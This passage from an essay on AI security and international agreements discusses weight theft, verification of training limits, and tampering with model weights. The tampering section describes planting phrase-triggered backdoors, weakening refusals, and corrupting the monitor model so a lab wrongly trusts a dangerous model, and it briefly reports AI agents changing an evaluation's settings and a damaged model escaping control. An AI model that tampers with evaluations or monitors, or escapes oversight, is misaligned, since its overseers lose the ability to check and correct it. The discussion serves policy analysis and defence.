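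A limit on training would remain more effective after a theft, because it works by restricting the use of large numbers of chips. It would become less effective if the stolen model could do AI research, since a thief might use the model to find training methods that need much less compute. AI Futures Project already worries about "dark compute", meaning chips hidden from an agreement's inspectors.

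An agreement would also make existing models more tempting to steal. Suppose the United States and China agreed to train nothing more capable than a certain level, and an American lab already had an unreleased model above it. China could not train a match under the agreement, but it could steal the model's weights. Because the theft would require no training run, inspectors would find nothing wrong at Chinese data centres. The lab would have to protect the weights extremely well or delete them, and it could not easily prove to China that it had deleted every copy.

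Checking an agreement can itself help spies, because an evaluator with access like an employee's is one more person whom a foreign government could bribe or threaten. AI Futures Project has even recommended publishing all AI research as part of an international deal, which would make cheating harder but would give away every algorithmic insight. It notes that less would be lost if Chinese companies were going to steal the insights anyway. But poor secrecy also makes limits on running models much harder to enforce.

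Some verification methods reveal less. Inspectors could fit a data centre's network with devices that show whether the centre is training models or only running them, without reading the weights. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian uses of AI. That seems too optimistic, since the labs now use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could still tell the difference, but would need new hardware to do so reliably against a state.

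### Tampering with a model

An attacker who can copy a model's weights may also be able to change them. Reading and altering a file require different permissions, but an attacker who takes full control of the machine storing the weights usually gets both. The attacker could then make the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared, or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In July, OpenAI's own agents changed the settings of an evaluation, which showed that intruders may do more than read files.

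Limits on outgoing data do much less to prevent this, because the changes would be coming in. Even over a 100,000-bit-per-second connection, where stealing the weights would take years, ten megabytes of changes would pass in about 13 minutes. Labs also have to let in enormous amounts of training data, any of which could carry an attack.

A lab can protect a finished model from tampering by storing a digital fingerprint of the file separately and regularly checking that the two still match. This doesn't work during training, because training changes the weights at every step. An attacker could also leave the main model alone and corrupt the smaller model that monitors it for misbehaviour. The lab might then trust the monitor even when the main model had become dangerous.

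Tampering matters for every response to the choice that Aschenbrenner describes. A country that raced on despite weak security might win and then depend on a model that its rival had altered. Under MAIM, tampering costs less than a missile strike, but it is dangerous because a damaged model might escape its owner's control and harm the saboteur as well. Two countries that had agreed to slow down could each tamper with the other's models to hold it back further. Tampering would be very hard to prove, because models often misbehave without it.

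### Which response suits which risk

The best response depends on how likely a rival is to steal the decisive model before the labs are secure. In the table, "certain" means that no achievable defence would keep the rival out, so waiting for better security would not help.

| Theft is | Strongest response | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Race on for the largest lead, or slow down within the lead for safety | The lead is real, so the leader can decide how to use it | A rival that cannot steal the model may attack |
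| Likely | Slow the training of dangerous models until the labs are secure | Defences can catch up before the decisive model exists | A complete stop could put the rival ahead |
| Certain | Refuse to race and agree to limit training, with sabotage as the threat behind the agreement | Nobody can keep superintelligence to itself | Copies of existing models escape the limits |
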